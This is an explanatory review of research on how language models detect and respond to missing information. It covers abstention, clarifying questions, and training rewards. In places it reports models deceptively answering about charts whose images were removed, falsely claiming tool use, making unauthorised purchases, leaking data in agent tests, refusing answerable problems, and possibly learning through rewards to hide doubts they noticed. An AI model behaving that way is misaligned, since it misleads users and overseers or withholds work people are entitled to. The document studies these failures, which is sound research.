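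Comparing a probe with a model's answers can also exaggerate the gap between what the model registers and what it says. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's own responses detected 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points. But AUROC is not a detection rate, and a model that registers most hazards could still have a low detection rate if it raises an alarm only when the evidence is very strong. The probe also learned from labelled examples.

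### Whether the signal affects the answer

A probe can find information in a model's activations whether or not the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the response changes. Slobodkin and colleagues did this in 2023 by erasing the signal their probes had found, and the models became worse at abstaining.

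In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5, which takes both images and text. For example, they might show the model a dog lying in a meadow and ask whether the dog is lying on a bed. The model answered only 48.0% of such questions correctly, compared with 88.6% of open questions such as "What is the dog lying on?"

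Kim and colleagues found neurons (single units of the network) that responded differently to a word depending on whether the image contained what it named. Switching off 900 of the most sensitive ones, about a quarter of one per cent of the total, reduced accuracy on the misleading questions to 41.5%, while switching off 900 random neurons had almost no effect. Doubling the activity of the sensitive neurons raised accuracy to 50.5%. The model therefore uses this signal, but strengthening it still left about half of the answers wrong. These questions also name the absent object, so the model only has to check whether it is in the image, whereas James's problem doesn't mention a sprint length.

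The evidence for mathematics problems is mixed. Xiros and colleagues pushed activations in the directions their two probes had found. In Qwen3-4B, this made the model abstain more often, but strong pushes also made it abstain on well over half of the solvable problems, up from 1%. Pushing only when the first probe indicated an unsolvable problem prevented most of these wrong abstentions. In Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, the pushes changed the probe readings but had no detectable effect on abstention. In those two models, the probes seem to have found something that accompanies unsolvable problems but doesn't determine how the model responds.

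Liu and colleagues instead used their probe to trigger a warning while the model is reasoning. At the end of each segment of reasoning, the probe uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If that probability passes a threshold, the program inserts a warning that information may be missing, with instructions to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on anything unspecified. The program also lets the model finish early. The table shows the results as percentages.

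| Model | Abstained before | Abstained after | Answerable problems correct before | Answerable problems correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

The alarm is useful because the models abstained much more often and still did almost as well on answerable problems. They also gave correct reasons for abstaining more often. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share of unanswerable problems for which it gave a correct reason rose from 14.4% to 53.2%, so in most of the new abstentions the model identified why the problem could not be answered.

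But much of the improvement came from the inserted passage. Without it, the alarm and early finish raised that model's abstention rate only to 26.1%. Because the passage contains a hint that something may be wrong, the improvement doesn't prove that the model had already detected the flaw without reporting it. The method also worked without the probe. When the program instead asked for an interim answer at each pause and stepped in if the answer was "I don't know", the same model abstained on 53.1% of unanswerable problems, though it solved slightly fewer answerable ones.

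Kamiński and colleagues tested a simpler alarm, which replaced the answer with a fixed refusal whenever the probe classified a question as unanswerable. Across four models, it raised the share of questions handled correctly from 32–43% to 52–61%. A one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate did better on every model, with 58–66%. The main problem was setting the threshold. For two of the models, an alarm trained on other kinds of question flagged at least 94% of the mathematics problems and none of the questions about one set of text passages.

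## Incomplete requests to assistants and agents in use

Researchers made nearly all the incomplete problems in the earlier tests by editing complete ones. People who use assistants leave things out when an upload fails, when they forget to give a date, or when they don't realise that an old injury matters to a question about their knee. Unlike in James's problem, the obvious guess about what is missing is often right. Someone who asks for a summary of an article without giving a length will probably be happy with a few paragraphs. So an assistant has to decide both whether something is missing and whether it is worth asking about.

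### Images that never arrived

In 2025, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. A grader classified 87% of the responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them, so the test closely resembled the training.

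Progress was uneven. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports failure rates on the same kind of test for the next two versions, counting any attempt to answer as a failure.

| Model | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 54.0 |

The strict prompts include instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention a missing chart. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized the output format over abstaining. That explains the difference between its two scores, but not why it also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient. GPT-5's 9% may not be comparable with these figures, because the earlier test counted deceptive responses rather than attempts.

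In real conversations, OpenAI's monitors classified 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. These figures cover every kind of deception, including invented citations and false claims about tools. GPT-5.2 could do worse than GPT-5.1 when an image is missing and still mislead users less often overall, presumably because few real requests refer to an image that wasn't provided.

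*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 much newer models on 1,116 items each and counted how often their responses explicitly stated that an image was missing. The rate averaged 9.2% but varied greatly between models.

| Model | Said that the image was missing |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% |
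| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% |

These figures may understate how often models noticed the gap, because a model that noticed it but worked from the text without saying so would get no credit. Safety filters also blocked some of the Claude models' responses, so the rates for those models may be too low. The results don't include how often models complained about a missing image when the image was there.

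Even so, the scores are surprisingly low, given how obvious a missing image is. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems, which require much more thought. This suggests that the low scores reflect how readily a model mentions a missing image more than its ability to detect one.

### Tools that are absent or broken

Assistants can also claim to have used a tool they don't have, such as a web search. Anthropic tests for this with 500 prompts that need an unavailable tool, such as one for running code or reading files. Another 500 prompts refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on the tool prompts, according to the news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*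 (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the newer model as less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs.

OpenAI's models have improved on a similar test, in which every browsing tool call returns an error. The share of deceptive responses was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5, and OpenAI later reported about 9% for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's trouble with missing images therefore did not extend to broken tools.

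In September 2026, OpenAI tested models on tasks that would normally need a search, with the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers failed to disclose the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. The ratio alone doesn't show how far to trust either model, because failure rates of 50% and 5% would give the same ratio as 5% and 0.5%. OpenAI left out the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent these failures, so they should be less common in its own products.

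### Tool calls without a required value

A tool that books restaurants might need a city, date, time and party size. The model has to fill in these values, called parameters, before it can use the tool. If a user asks for a table on Friday without naming a city, the model can ask for the city, look for it in an earlier message, or make one up. A made-up value can do more harm here than in James's problem, because the tool acts on it, and the user may see only that the booking succeeded.

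A fair test has to withhold a value that the model being tested can't find elsewhere. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) describes one way to write requests with a missing value. Another model receives a complete request and the tool calls that fulfil it, then rewrites the request with one value left out and everything else almost unchanged. It also writes the question an assistant should ask and the user's reply.

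The best-known test of this kind is part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking run by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In its missing-parameter conversations, the user leaves out a value that the model can't look up, then supplies it in a later message. To pass, the model must wait for the value and then complete the whole task correctly. A model that asks the right question but makes a mistake later also fails, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model didn't notice the missing value.

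*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) separately tests a model's decision to use a tool, ask for missing information, or say that the available tools can't help. Some of the requests are complete, so a model can't do well by always asking. The researchers found that models built to use tools still had a lot of room for improvement.

An agent can also ask for some of the missing values and guess the rest. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) scores this behavior on a five-point scale. An agent that goes ahead without asking gets 1, and one that asks for everything it needs and uses the answers correctly gets 5. The grader is told which values are missing and which questions the agent should ask. But the scale applies only to incomplete requests, so it doesn't penalize needless questions about complete ones.

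### Coding tasks with details removed

An agent that writes software may work for an hour before anyone sees the result, so a wrong assumption at the start can waste much of that work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much it helps agents to be able to ask questions. They took real reports of software problems from GitHub and shortened them, removing important details. Some agents received the full report, some received only the short one, and some received the short one but could question a simulated user who had the full version.

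Agents that could ask questions did up to 74% better than agents that could not. At that relative gain, an agent that solved 20% of the tasks without asking would solve about 35% by asking. But the models struggled to tell complete reports from incomplete ones and were poor at deciding when to ask.

Results like these depend on how much the simulated user knows. A simulated user with access to the correct solution could reveal details that a real user would never have. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) avoids this by never showing its simulated user the solution or the tests that check it.

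The instructions to the agent matter too. *ClarEval* (2026) makes short programming exercises incomplete by leaving out information, removing a constraint or replacing precise wording with something vague. For example, a task to sort numbers from largest to smallest might lose the order, or might become a request to "organise" them. The agent's instructions tell it to ask questions if a task lacks critical details. As with the hints in mathematics tests, this probably makes agents ask more often than they would in ordinary use. (*Asking What Matters* (2026) instead trains agents to ask better questions about such tasks.)

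Agents can still fail at a task after getting the missing information. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user modelled on real coding sessions gives incomplete instructions, then gradually reveals further requirements, inspects the agent's work and asks for changes until the agent has the complete task. The strongest models solved only about half as many tasks with this user as they did on the same tasks without one, although they did more work.

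Failing to draw out information was rarely the agents' only problem. As feedback accumulated, they also introduced bugs, forgot requirements and broke working code. Users who know clearly what they want would therefore do better to write it all down at the start than to rely on the agent's questions. But many people discover what they want only when they see a first attempt, so they need an agent that can handle changes.

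Sometimes the code itself is missing. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 tasks that didn't match the code it was given, the model tended to write the entire program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, because the model was trying to follow the user's request and did not falsely claim success. But a user who had opened the wrong folder would presumably want to be told before the model wrote a new program.

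### Health questions without the patient's details

A patient may not know which details a doctor would want. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Models that received the full description named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used any other source they chose.

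Part of the reason was that participants often left out details the model needed. But they also failed to act on correct suggestions, so better questions from the model would not have closed the whole gap. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old.

A newer model can have the same difficulty. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has models talk to simulated users with different personalities. It compares two conversations that began with the same user message and the same reply from GPT-6 Sol. One simulated user volunteered details, such as earlier long-sightedness that wasn't corrected, and GPT-6 Sol used them. The other, who was private and short of time, asked it to stay focused and confirm the next steps. GPT-6 Sol did so but never obtained some of the missing history.

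A single pair of conversations can't show how often the problem occurs, but it illustrates a conflict between what a user asks for and what a good answer requires. *PersonaChatBench* suggests that the assistant briefly explain why its questions matter, then ask only a few. That would take little of the user's time, and the advice would depend less on whether the user knows what to mention.

*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) examines questions that patients asked while caring for a wound. A patient might want to know which side of a dressing should face the skin, or which packet contains the Vaseline, when the assistant can't see the dressing or the packets. One of the five common failures was treating something the model couldn't see as established. By contrast, when a patient who had just wiped a counter asked how GPT-4o knew it was clean, the model replied that it didn't know.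 The better responses left such points open and described what patients could check for themselves.

It is less clear that models should simply ask more questions. According to *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), prompting models to ask questions made their diagnoses worse on *MediQ*, a 2024 test that gave them incomplete patient cases and let them request more information. Yet *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found that four models scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, when the prompt encouraged questions about missing facts.

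The two results may not conflict. A model in *MediQ* had to turn the patient's answers into a diagnosis, so a badly chosen question could add length but no useful information. The newer prompt recommends questions only when the missing fact could materially change the answer, and otherwise encourages guidance based on stated assumptions. It also tells the model to check the request for mistakes, which may account for some of the improvement.

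An assistant can choose a useful question by comparing the possible explanations and asking about the fact that best separates them. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) does this with a map of medical facts and their relationships. The framework keeps asking until it has enough information or the map contains no further informative question. If a cough has two likely causes that both produce a fever, but only one results from taking a certain medicine, then asking about the medicine is much more useful than asking about the fever.

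*Decide, Ask, or Defer* adds the option of passing the case to a clinician. This is needed when neither the model nor the patient can supply the missing fact, for instance because it requires a blood test.

### What happens in conversations

Assistants ask for clarification much less often than people do. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues compared chatbot logs with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The models were a third as likely as the people playing assistant to start a clarification. Early misunderstandings also predicted trouble later in the conversation.

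The threefold difference may exaggerate how much more often assistants should ask. The people playing the assistant handled tasks such as hotel and restaurant bookings, which require a date, a place and a number of guests. Chatbot users request many things that need no such details, including poems and explanations. The logs also predate the current generation of models.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, published by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues in 2025, shows the harm of guessing too early more clearly. They split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and mathematics into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the full instructions at once.

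The drop came from receiving the instructions one piece at a time, not from the splitting itself. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they did about 95% as well as with the original wording. When the pieces came one at a time, models often filled in the missing details and produced a full solution too soon, then kept parts of it after new information showed that it was wrong. The average score was about 31 out of 100 when the first attempt at an answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and about 64 when it came in the last fifth.

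That comparison doesn't prove that waiting would have doubled the scores, because models may answer sooner on some kinds of task than on others. The simulated user also revealed the pieces whether or not the model asked for them. A real user who saw a wrong answer might point out the mistake, which would make an early attempt more useful than it was here. But *SWE-INTERACT* allows such corrections, and the much newer models it tested still struggled.

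Given the result about the list, a user whose conversation has gone wrong will probably do better to start a new one with everything in one message than to correct the model again.

### When it pays to ask

An assistant still need not ask about every unstated detail, since almost every request leaves something open. People rarely say whether an email should be translated into the French of Paris or Montreal, or which colours a chart should use. People routinely fill such gaps for one another, and an assistant that asked about each one would be more trouble than it was worth.

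Let p be the chance that the best guess is wrong, c the cost of a wrong guess and a the cost of asking. Then it pays to ask if

p × c > a.

Suppose the guess has a 10% chance of being wrong and answering a question takes the user two minutes. If a wrong guess would waste an hour, guessing loses an average of 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. If a wrong guess would waste only ten minutes, the average loss is one minute, so the agent should guess. The two options are equally good when a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes.

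Several small gaps can together justify a question even if none of them would alone. If an agent has to make five independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single message asking about all five may be well worth the user's time.

An average can also hide which users get the wrong guesses. A guess that is right for 90% of users may be wrong every time for the other 10%, such as people in a small country who ask about "the prime minister" and keep getting answers about another country's, so p is close to 1 for them. An assistant that remembers a user's earlier answers can avoid repeating either the error or the question.

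Stating an assumption is often better than asking or guessing silently. It takes the user a few seconds to read, and it works well when the result is quick to redo. If an assistant notes at the top of a summary that it is for a general reader, an expert can ask for another. But after an hour of work on the wrong version of a program, a stated assumption only makes the mistake easier to find and doesn't recover the lost time.

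OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a policy much like this rule. Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. When it writes software, it can keep working on the parts that don't depend on the answer, so asking causes less delay. If no answer comes, it makes sensible assumptions on minor points but waits on consequential ones. The announcement gives examples of this behavior but no figures for how often Astra asks or guesses correctly.

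Models can also fail by asking needless questions. OpenAI tests its models for this and lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the behaviours it found in GPT-5.1.

Whether asking saves time therefore depends on a model's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 requests would lead to a wrong guess that wastes ten minutes and that, as before, each question takes two minutes.

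| Policy | Questions asked | Time spent on questions | Time lost to wrong guesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 1,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 2,000 minutes | 0 | 2,000 minutes |
| Ask in 60 of the 100 cases and 90 of the other 900 | 150 | 300 minutes | 400 minutes | 700 minutes |
| Ask in 60 of the 100 cases and 270 of the other 900 | 330 | 660 minutes | 400 minutes | 1,060 minutes |

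The last two policies have the same detection rate, 60%. Compared with never asking, asking saves five hours when the false-alarm rate is 10% but takes an hour longer when it is 30%. Readers can't tell these two policies apart from studies that report only how often a model asks about incomplete requests.

The rule also works only if the model notices the gap. A model that doesn't notice the missing city has no reason to doubt its guess. Developers can avoid this problem for the riskiest actions by listing them in advance and requiring the user's approval each time.

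OpenAI tested such a policy on simulated office tasks designed to cause mistakes, partly through ambiguous instructions. The policy told models when to stop and get approval, for example before a purchase. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Leaks of private data fell from 14.1% to 8.8% for Sol but did not fall for Astra (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). A rule about when to ask is less likely to prevent leaks because a purchase is easy to recognise as an action that needs approval, while an agent may send a file to the wrong person without identifying it as a leak.

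## Prompts and training that help models find gaps

Developers can use prompts or training to help a model notice gaps and act on them. A prompt takes minutes to write and can be used with any model, while training on incomplete problems takes much more effort and requires access to the model's weights. Either method can also make a model refuse problems it could have solved.

### Telling the model to check first

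Gu and colleagues prompted two reasoning models to check that they had all the necessary information before reasoning further. The models were to report anything missing or ambiguous, or otherwise answer in as few tokens as possible. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Model and prompt | Recognised the gap | Abstained | Complete problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ordinary | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
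| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, check first | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, check first | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |

With the new prompt, abstention roughly tripled, and accuracy on complete problems fell by about three points. Most of the gain came from the models acting more often on gaps they already tended to recognise. Recognised gaps led to abstention about 40% of the time with the ordinary prompt and more than 90% of the time with the new one. For the smaller model, that change alone would have raised abstention from 18.6% to about 42%. The new prompt's instruction to be brief may explain some of the lost accuracy, so removing it might make the loss smaller.

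In a 2026 study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, small reasoning models that were given a warning still abstained less reliably than people. The study has no results without the warning, so it can't show how much the warning helped.

Vaguer instructions seem to help less. When Tong and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to express its uncertainty in words, it scored 9.58 out of 100 on their incomplete problems, hardly better than the 8.66 scored by a version trained only on complete problems.

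Examples can work better than instructions. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) put five worked examples in the prompt. One was an unanswerable question with a reply that declined to answer and explained why. They tested models on questions with missing information, false premises or no known answer.

| Model | Abstained | Abstained with the right reason | Answerable questions correct | Answerable questions declined |
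|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| with examples | 59.2 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 12.7 |
| with examples | 45.9 | 36.7 | 58.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9 | 30.7 | 71.9 | 11.5 |
| with examples | 66.2 | 60.1 | 70.8 | 15.0 |

With the examples, the 7B model gave the right reason for 36.7% of the questions instead of 2.3%, though it did not abstain more often. Evidently, it could already identify many of the problems but had not been explaining them.

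A prompt can also push a model towards guessing. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that GEPA, the program Fox and colleagues used to improve their judge's prompt, produced such a prompt for incomplete programming tasks. The prompt told the model to use the usual conventions of coding-challenge datasets to infer the missing details, but the resulting programs still failed. Asking the user a question presumably earns no score when the only measure is whether a program passes its tests. In the same paper, an optimised guideline did improve abstention when it was designed to help the model detect underspecified requests.

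Longer answers could also make a prompt look better than it is, but all four models still scored higher with the clinical prompt in *KMed-31B Technical Report* after an adjustment for length. The prompt also includes an instruction to keep essential qualifications when a user asks for brevity. This might help with requests like those where GPT-5.2 followed a strict output format instead of mentioning a missing chart.

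### Listing what the answer needs

A more demanding prompt has the model work out what the answer depends on before it tries to find the answer. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models*, divide this into three steps:

1. Identify what the question asks for and what a complete solution would require.
2. Work backwards from the solution and list every condition it depends on, with the information each one needs.
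3. Mark each condition as available, derivable from what the problem gives, or missing.

In James's problem, the distance depends on the number of sprints and the length of each. The model can calculate the number of sprints, since he runs 3 of them 3 times a week, but has to mark their length as missing.

The researchers tested this on ordinary school problems and on a harder set, both with and without information deleted. The models had to say whether information was missing, so the ordinary prompt also asked about gaps. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

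| Model and problems | Incomplete, ordinary | Incomplete, with list | Complete, ordinary | Complete, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, school | 90.4 | 94.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5, harder | 61.5 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 98.4 |
| GPT-3.5, school | 30.8 | 82.7 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| GPT-3.5, harder | 20.5 | 59.0 | 80.6 | 75.8 |

With this method, GPT-5 found more of the gaps and raised fewer false alarms. Better detection came with more false alarms only for GPT-3.5 on the harder problems. But the test sets are small. GPT-5 improved on six of the 39 harder incomplete problems and two of the 52 incomplete school problems. The method used 2.3 times as many tokens as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

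A list could plausibly reduce both kinds of error, because the model has to name a specific missing condition before it can claim a gap. The same idea worked in document review, where a model listed the facts and checked each one. But what goes on the list matters a great deal. A crude version that Fox and colleagues tried, with about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. Working backwards from the question helps keep the list short, since most of what a problem could mention doesn't affect the answer.

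Even with the prompt, models sometimes marked a quantity as missing when they could have derived it, or lost track when the answer depended on a long chain of conditions. They also gave vague verdicts, such as saying that a problem about moving objects needed "additional parameters" without specifying whether it lacked a speed, a time or a distance. The published scores measure only whether models correctly judged that a gap existed or not, so they don't show how often models named the right one.

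### Checking whether the documents are enough

Many assistants search for relevant documents and then answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents may be on the right subject but not contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a separate check for this in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient for a question if and only if the question has at least one plausible answer given the information in the context.

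The definition doesn't mention the true answer, so a system can apply it to questions that come without answers. A document that gives the wrong birthplace therefore counts as sufficient for a question about where someone was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

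Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases when the prompt included one worked example, and on 87% without the example. The check is therefore fairly reliable, at least on questions with short factual answers.

Models also need this help because having documents made them less cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without documents and 18.6% with them. Some of this drop is expected, since documents are meant to help models answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

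Joren and colleagues decided against having models abstain whenever the documents fail the check, because the models were right 35% to 62% of the time even with insufficient documents. Sometimes the model already knew the answer, and sometimes a document supplied one step of the reasoning and the model knew the rest. Suppose 50 of 100 questions have insufficient documents and the model would answer 40% of those correctly. Abstaining on all 50 would avoid at most 30 wrong answers and lose 20 right ones.

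Their own method combines the verdict on the documents with the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A simple formula turns the two into a risk score, and the system abstains when the score passes a threshold. Among the questions that the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%. The threshold also determines how many questions go unanswered. If an operator sets it so that the system answers 70% of questions, the other 30% will include some that the model would have got right.

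For one model, Gemma 27B, the check gave no benefit on a set of questions that combine two to four facts. Joren and colleagues attribute this to the model's low accuracy (18.4%) on those questions. The low-compute version of the check may also have contributed, because it split the documents into pieces of 1,600 tokens and rated them sufficient only if at least one piece was sufficient by itself. It could therefore miss an answer whose facts were spread over two pieces.

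Joren and colleagues also tried training models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Training could make Mistral abstain more often, but it then gave fewer correct answers.

### Why rewarding correct answers favours guessing

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for the correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's guess has probability p of being right, then

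expected reward for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,
expected reward for abstaining = 0.

Guessing earns a higher reward on average whenever p is above zero. Liang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues for the general point that common training objectives reward models for answering even when the question can't support an answer.

A penalty for wrong answers would change this. With a penalty of w, guessing has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) × w, which is positive only when p is greater than w/(1 + w). If the penalty is 1, the model should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. But if the training set has no incomplete problems, the model learns when it is likely to be wrong about complete ones and nothing directly about incomplete ones.

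### Adding unanswerable problems to the training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this kind of training affects abstention and then tried to restore it. They started with about 40,000 competition problems and used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some of them unanswerable, by deleting key information or making one of four other changes. o3-mini could choose the change that suited each problem or leave the problem as it was.

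In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, and the list ran from 1 to 69. The altered version no longer makes clear that the list starts with 1. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which also gives the right average if the list runs from 27 to 44. A model trained partly on altered problems replied that it didn't know, because the starting number and the length of the list were both unknown.

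Two of the researchers checked 300 alterations by hand and found that 87% of o3-mini's had worked. So about one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems probably had an answer or some other fault, and training wrongly rewarded models for refusing them. The researchers tested models on 246 altered problems that people had verified.

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the refusal rate of all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of unanswerable word problems to 8%. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with altered ones. The table compares the results of the two kinds of training, in per cent.

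| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Same, with 10% altered | School problems correct | Same, with 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 80 | 80 |

The effect is very large for three of the models. The smallest model began to refuse reliably only when 30% of the problems were altered. Accuracy on answerable problems also fell further as more problems were altered. With 50% altered, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

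The problems included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the results apply to models given that hint.

The reward itself may explain part of the lost accuracy. It gives 1 for refusing an unanswerable problem and 0 for refusing an answerable one, which is no worse than a wrong answer. Take a hard problem that the model solves 5% of the time, and suppose that it can't tell whether the problem is one of the altered 10%. Then

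expected reward for answering = 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045,
expected reward for refusing = 0.10 × 1 = 0.10.

So the model does better by refusing every problem of that kind. If refusing an answerable problem cost 1 point, the expected reward for refusing would drop to 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, and the model would have an incentive to answer. Song and colleagues report only accuracy on answerable problems, so it is unclear how many of the lost correct answers became refusals.

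Liang and colleagues tested such a penalty, using Song and colleagues' problems. Without it, their 3B model declined 36.2% of answerable questions and answered 46.1% correctly. With a penalty of 1, it declined 20.4% and answered 57.2% correctly, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined also fell, from 82.4% to 68.1%.

The source of the incomplete problems also matters. Tong and colleagues ran their training with three sets of the same size. Training on altered problems from Song and colleagues' set led to a score of 47.35 on the 274 test problems, compared with 51.73 for Tong and colleagues' own problems and 15.41 for a set made by removing one link from artificial problems. To make their own problems, Tong and colleagues have a model map the steps from each fact to the answer, alter a fact on that path, and rewrite the problem so that it reads naturally. They made the test problems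 the same way, which probably favoured their own training set but can't explain why Song and colleagues' set did so much better than the artificial one.

A model may learn to detect signs of editing instead of missing information. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) deletes a sentence containing a number, has a model judge whether the rest of the problem is still solvable, and labels the sentence essential or redundant. Problems that have lost only a redundant sentence would make good training examples of complete problems, because a model that only detected deletions would wrongly refuse them.

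### Rewarding a model for stopping when it notices

Song and colleagues reward only the final response. Tsvilodub and colleagues also look at the reasoning, because they had found that models often mention a gap early and then carry on. Their reward for a response is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × e, with e = (n − k)/n.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and a final response, and a program splits the reasoning into n sentences.
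2. A second model checks the final response. The value of acc is 1 for a correct answer to a complete problem or an abstention on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.
3. The second model also looks for the first sentence that mentions missing information, and k is its position. To save time, it reads only the first 1,000 tokens.
4. The value of e is the share of the reasoning that comes after sentence k. If no sentence mentions missing information, e is 0.

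For each problem, the model writes several responses, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Here are four possible responses to James's problem without the sprint length.

| Response | acc | e | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops at 12, abstains | 1 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops at 40, abstains | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
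| Never mentions the gap, answers 540 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops at 40, answers 540 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The top two rows show the intended effect, and the bottom two show a possible side effect, because a model that guesses gets four times the reward if it never mentions a doubt. Training could therefore teach some models not to mention gaps instead of teaching them to act on them. Tsvilodub and colleagues considered a related trick, in which a model earns more by mentioning the gap later, but the first mention stayed in about the same place in the smaller models and moved earlier in the largest. They don't report how often the trained models never mentioned a gap.

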